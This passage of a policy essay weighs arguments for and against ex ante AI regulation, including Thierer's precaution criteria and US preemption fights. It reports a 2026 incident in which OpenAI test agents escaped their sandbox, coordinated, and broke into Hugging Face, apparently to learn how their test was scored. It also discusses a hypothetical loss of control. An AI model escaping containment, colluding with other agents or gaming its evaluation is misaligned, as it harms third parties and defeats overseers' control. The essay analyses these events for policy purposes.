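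According to the notes, regulators rely on crude models. An official who changes a rule may consider the direct effect and perhaps one further consequence, but a society responds in ways far too complicated to follow. Even total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something a person could understand. Central control also spreads errors. If the people at the top are corrupt, or if information is distorted on its way to them, everyone below is affected. A mistake by one of several competing companies needn't affect the rest.

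These are good reasons not to let one office direct a whole technology. They are weaker reasons to oppose a narrow rule, such as a crash-test requirement for cars, which doesn't require a model of society. The first objection also works against the accelerationists. If society is too chaotic for anyone to predict what a regulation will do, it is hard to see how they can know that faster AI will make people better off.

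Prices also leave out much of the value of innovation. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. Smith replies that philanthropy never supplies enough of anything, so governments have to fund research, as they did with the Human Genome Project. A government that funds research has to choose which projects to support, and it may as well discuss the choice first.

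### Variety, fitness and ruin

The notes also argue that central control suppresses the variety a civilisation needs to adapt. The argument rests on a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As the notes word it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs among its members.

Suppose, for example, that half of a population has one offspring each, the other half has three, and offspring inherit their parents' fertility. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, three-quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average rises to 2.5. The increase, 0.5, is the variance divided by the old average. If everyone had two offspring, there would be no variance and no increase.

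Fisher's theorem is narrower than the version in the notes. It concerns heritable differences and covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from natural selection. If the environment also gets worse, perhaps because competitors are improving too, average fitness may not rise. Selection also uses up variety, and the theorem doesn't explain where more will come from.

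A more serious problem is that fitness is not welfare. In biology, fitness is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves, and a virus that spreads faster is fitter however ill it makes people. The nearest equivalent in a market is growth. A company that makes its product more addictive may grow faster than its competitors while leaving its customers worse off.

This may not trouble Verdon, because the goal in the notes is a civilisation that captures more and more energy, and the notes express no particular allegiance to biological life. But Andreessen says that machines work for us, and his charge of murder makes sense only if human lives are what count. He therefore needs a further argument to show that adaptation leads to human welfare.

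Variety also has a cost, since selection works by letting failures disappear. That is acceptable when each failure is separate. Imagine a bet that triples a player's wealth or destroys all of it, with even odds. On average it multiplies wealth by 1.5. If 1,024 people each make the bet ten times, independently, about one of them will still have any money. That person will have 59,049 times the original stake, so the average wealth of the whole group will have grown almost 58-fold. But a single player who makes the same ten bets survives with a probability of

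(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about once in a thousand tries.

Most new products put only their investors' money at risk. If an app fails, everyone else carries on, so a society can tolerate thousands of failures for the sake of a few successes. But if an AI system capable of killing everyone failed, humanity might not survive to try again. The case for variety is therefore strong for ordinary software and weak for any technology that could fail this way.

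The notes also suggest that many small states with different systems of government could compete for members, and that the best systems would emerge. By the same reasoning, it would be useful for governments to try different rules for AI, including strict ones, and making every government permissive would suppress that variety too.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders discuss the manifesto. The firm has also spent heavily on political campaigns over AI law.

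## The dispute over AI law in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Thierer later moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market research group, and in 2023 he published three studies there that apply his default to AI. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer 2023), he says the law should generally treat AI businesses as "innocent until proven guilty". He most dislikes the proposal for "unlawfulness by default", which would require developers to show that a system is harmless before deploying it.

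### What would replace rules made in advance

Thierer doesn't think AI would be lawless under this policy. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer 2023) lists existing remedies. The FTC can act against companies that deceive people about their AI. Safety agencies can recall dangerous products, as the road-safety regulator did in February 2023 when it made Tesla update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 cars. Injured people can sue for negligence or defective design. Civil-rights laws forbid discrimination in hiring, lending and housing. Insurers can demand better practices from the companies they cover.

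He would add soft law, meaning voluntary standards, codes of conduct and audits. He thinks the government's best role is to bring companies, critics and experts together to work these out "as problems develop", which is later than upstream deliberation would start. But he also calls it wise to build shared values into AI systems during design and to keep people involved at critical stages, and a company can hardly do either without some early discussion. He objects to officials imposing these practices, though he concedes that some ex ante limits may eventually become necessary.

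Most of these remedies protect customers, since recalls apply only to products on the market and contract claims depend on having a contract. A person who is harmed by an AI company's system but has no connection to the company has to rely mainly on the courts.

### Thierer on existential risk

The third study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer 2023), responds to Bostrom's claim that humanity cannot handle threats to its survival by trial and error. Thierer replies that this doesn't automatically make the precautionary principle the right default. He asks whether anyone could enforce global controls on AI, and whether the controls might be more dangerous than the technology.

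He answers the first question mostly by citing arms treaties that countries broke or refused to sign. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to make them. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 ban on landmines. He expects AI to be even harder to police than weapons, because code is intangible and researchers can work on ordinary consumer hardware. On the second question, he argues that effective enforcement would require worldwide surveillance of scientists, which could end in tyranny. In a 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he calls authoritarian control of computing a "very real existential risk" and the danger from powerful AI hypothetical.

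The point about hardware has become less convincing. Thierer himself now cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, and inspectors could find data centres on that scale far more easily than a hidden laboratory. A finished model is harder to control because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. If controls can work at all, they probably have to apply before or during training, which is a reason to discuss them early.

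Thierer also recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. That counts against Russell's confidence, but it is weak evidence of how close the danger came, because people could look back on the prediction only if humanity had survived.

Even on the gravest AI risks, Thierer argues against bans, licences and surveillance. He mainly recommends continuous dialogue about the risks among governments, developers and outside groups, which he describes as "perhaps the most important thing we can do".

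### The fight over state laws

In March 2024 Thierer told a House subcommittee that the country needed a national AI policy modelled on its internet policy of the 1990s. He thinks this policy should include preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Without it, a company that complies with Texas law might still break California's. He has also opposed individual state bills. A list of his work on the Technology Liberation Front blog includes February 2025 testimony against a Connecticut bill and a letter from the same month urging Virginia's governor to reject another. The governor vetoed the Virginia bill.

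In 2024 Thierer proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation, calling it a "learning period". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states with the loss of broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to pass a law.

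By June 2026 the White House was reportedly considering giving technology companies some preemption in return for their support of several online safety bills. Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow opposed the trade in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). They expected "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in place while the safety bills restricted speech and forced people to prove their age. Thierer was also losing confidence in the administration. In R Street's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026), he says its first priority now appeared to be "taking down Anthropic", the maker of the Claude models.

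Both sides then put money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on campaigns), with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes state regulation and wants a single national framework with light rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

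In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Leading the Future backs candidates of both parties, so this result doesn't mean its spending failed. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that the new Congress will investigate more than it legislates, and that states will keep passing laws about chatbots, deepfakes and data centres. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, is more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, he sees room for a light-touch bill because a strict one would have to survive a presidential veto. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, the states have an opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

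Preemption could also weaken Thierer's own system. Most American liability law is state law, and he argues that enforcers such as state attorneys general and consumer agencies make ex ante rules unnecessary. A federal law that overrode only AI-specific statutes would leave the remedies he relies on in place, but a broader one would remove some of them.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the proposal furthest from Thierer's. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the proposal would ban developing or deploying any AI system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The ban would also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

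Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would also stop development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process ready. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

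Sanders argues that a machine smarter than people could act independently of human control. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", Common Dreams reported. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to the prison terms, to a pause with no fixed end and to a cabinet department with power over computing, which they consider a threat to free speech and growth. They cite the projected $10.3 trillion of investment as a measure of what is at stake. They also argue that the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier proposal that the public take half of the big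 AI companies and share in the proceeds, because restricting AI would leave less to share.

The contradiction isn't serious, since a government can tax an industry and still forbid its most dangerous product. The investment figure is a better argument, because a long pause could leave expensive data centres idle. But heavy capital spending was one of Collingridge's warning signs that a technology is becoming hard to change, so a larger sum also strengthens the case for deciding soon what limits AI should have.

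The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weakest part. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement was about AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, whereas the bill's definition requires AI only to match people across a broad range of them. Current models already equal people at many tasks, so officials could read the permanent ban as covering products now on sale. Thierer's futility argument also still applies, because the United States would be pausing alone if other countries refused to sign an agreement.

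### The break-in at Hugging Face

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' announcement referred to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and some of them got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

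Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to report the incident, even under California's new law on the most advanced AI, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

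Thierer's colleague Mark Dalton responded for the R Street Institute in *Containment Failure* (R Street Institute 2026), which says the incident was a familiar kind of security failure and not a reason for new regulators. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. By its own analysis, the set-up for the public version of ChatGPT would have made a breakout more than 100 times less likely. Staff also treated early signs of trouble as minor faults. Dalton recommends better engineering and more security specialists on the test teams.

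This account of what went wrong is convincing, but it does little to support the case against ex ante rules. Thierer's usual objection to such rules is that nobody knows enough to write them. If the precautions were well understood, as Dalton says, a regulator could have required them without predicting anything new about AI.

In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for rules of roughly this kind. They point out that the harm occurred before any release, so a law that applies only to finished products would have missed it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also sees a blind spot in AI policy, and the headline of her Fortune commentary (Toner 2026) calls the break-in "just a matter of time".

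In one case, a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks made it harder to stop one, which supports Thierer's suspicion of advance controls. Hugging Face wanted to defend itself with leading American models but couldn't, so it used a Chinese one. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

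### Applying the five criteria

The table applies Thierer's five criteria for justified precaution to the break-in, which is a real case, and to a hypothetical loss of control over a far stronger system. In the hypothetical case, the system pursues its own aims and nobody can correct it or switch it off.

| Criterion | Break-in at Hugging Face | Loss of control over a far stronger system |
| --- | --- | --- |
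| Highly probable | Depends on what one counts | Experts disagree, and there is no track record |
| Tangible | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate | Yes | Date unknown, though it might happen fast |
| Irreversible | Mostly no | Yes, if people could never regain control |
| Catastrophic | No | Yes |

The break-in meets two of the criteria clearly and fails two. That leaves probability, which Thierer never ties to a unit. Suppose each agent has one chance in a thousand of breaking out, and that the agents act independently (the real ones didn't). For a single agent the harm is highly improbable. For a test with 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one breaks out is

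1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

so the same harm is now probable. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold, roughly the effect OpenAI attributes to its normal set-up, would lower the total to about 1.2 percent. A precaution that cheap is worth taking even though the harm was neither irreversible nor catastrophic, and the criteria leave out the cost of prevention.

Loss of control is a harder case for the test because the criteria conflict. The harm would be irreversible and catastrophic, which favours precaution, but it may be improbable and distant, which counts against precaution. Thierer does not say how to weigh the criteria, so a reader can reach either answer.

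Thierer's later writing leans towards precaution, perhaps more than he intended. In his 2023 study on existential risk, he joins the criteria with "or" and adds harms that threaten "life and limb". If meeting any one criterion were enough, loss of control would easily qualify, but so would minor injuries that are tangible and immediate. He also writes that killer robots pose risks that are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" and may need some precautionary regulation, without claiming that these risks are probable or immediate. Loss of control has the same three features, so the same reasoning should apply to it.

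Thierer distinguishes the two cases by arguing that drones are physical objects that officials can track, while controlling superintelligence means controlling code. That may be true, but it concerns whether a rule would work, which none of the five criteria in his test covers. His opposition to regulating superintelligence therefore depends much more on the belief that regulation would be futile than on that test.

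### Suing afterwards

Ex post remedies had at least a fair chance of working in the Hugging Face case because the damage was limited, the victim survived, and the responsible company was rich and easy to find. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks existing computer-crime laws are probably enough. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

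The suit is too recent to show whether the remedy works. But laws against breaking into computers were already in force in July, and they didn't deter OpenAI from running the test without its usual safeguards. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of other incidents in which experiments went wrong. The legal scholar Kate Klonick argued in Lawfare that OpenAI's account made the break-in sound like evidence of its models' power instead of negligence. If customers and investors read it that way, bad publicity won't do much to deter another break-in.

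If people lost control of an AI system, a lawsuit would come too late to repair anything. The threat of damages could still make companies careful beforehand, but no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a system with a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. Even at $1 million a life, far less than American regulators normally use, the expected loss is $80 trillion. The most the company can expect to pay is 1 percent of its value, or $10 billion, so it would save money by refusing a $20 billion safety measure that removed the danger entirely. Its owners would die too, which should make them more careful, but only if they believe in the risk. Insurance doesn't solve the problem, since no insurer could pay for the loss either.

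Thierer's best hope is that smaller failures come first and people learn from them. The break-in may be one such failure, and some companies have already responded. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort.

Learning this way takes time, and fast growth can leave too little of it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give the example of solar power, which the International Energy Agency underestimated for more than a decade while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. At that rate an industry doubles roughly every three years, so a regulator who needs six years to respond to a warning faces an industry four times as large.

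People also need to hear about failures to learn from them. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* objects that developers still largely decide how to test their models and what to disclose. A duty to report serious incidents would help fix this without making anyone wait for permission.

Negligence lawsuits also depend on foresight, because the court asks whether a careful company would have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. A developer that never discusses what its system might do is therefore badly prepared for the kind of law Thierer prefers.
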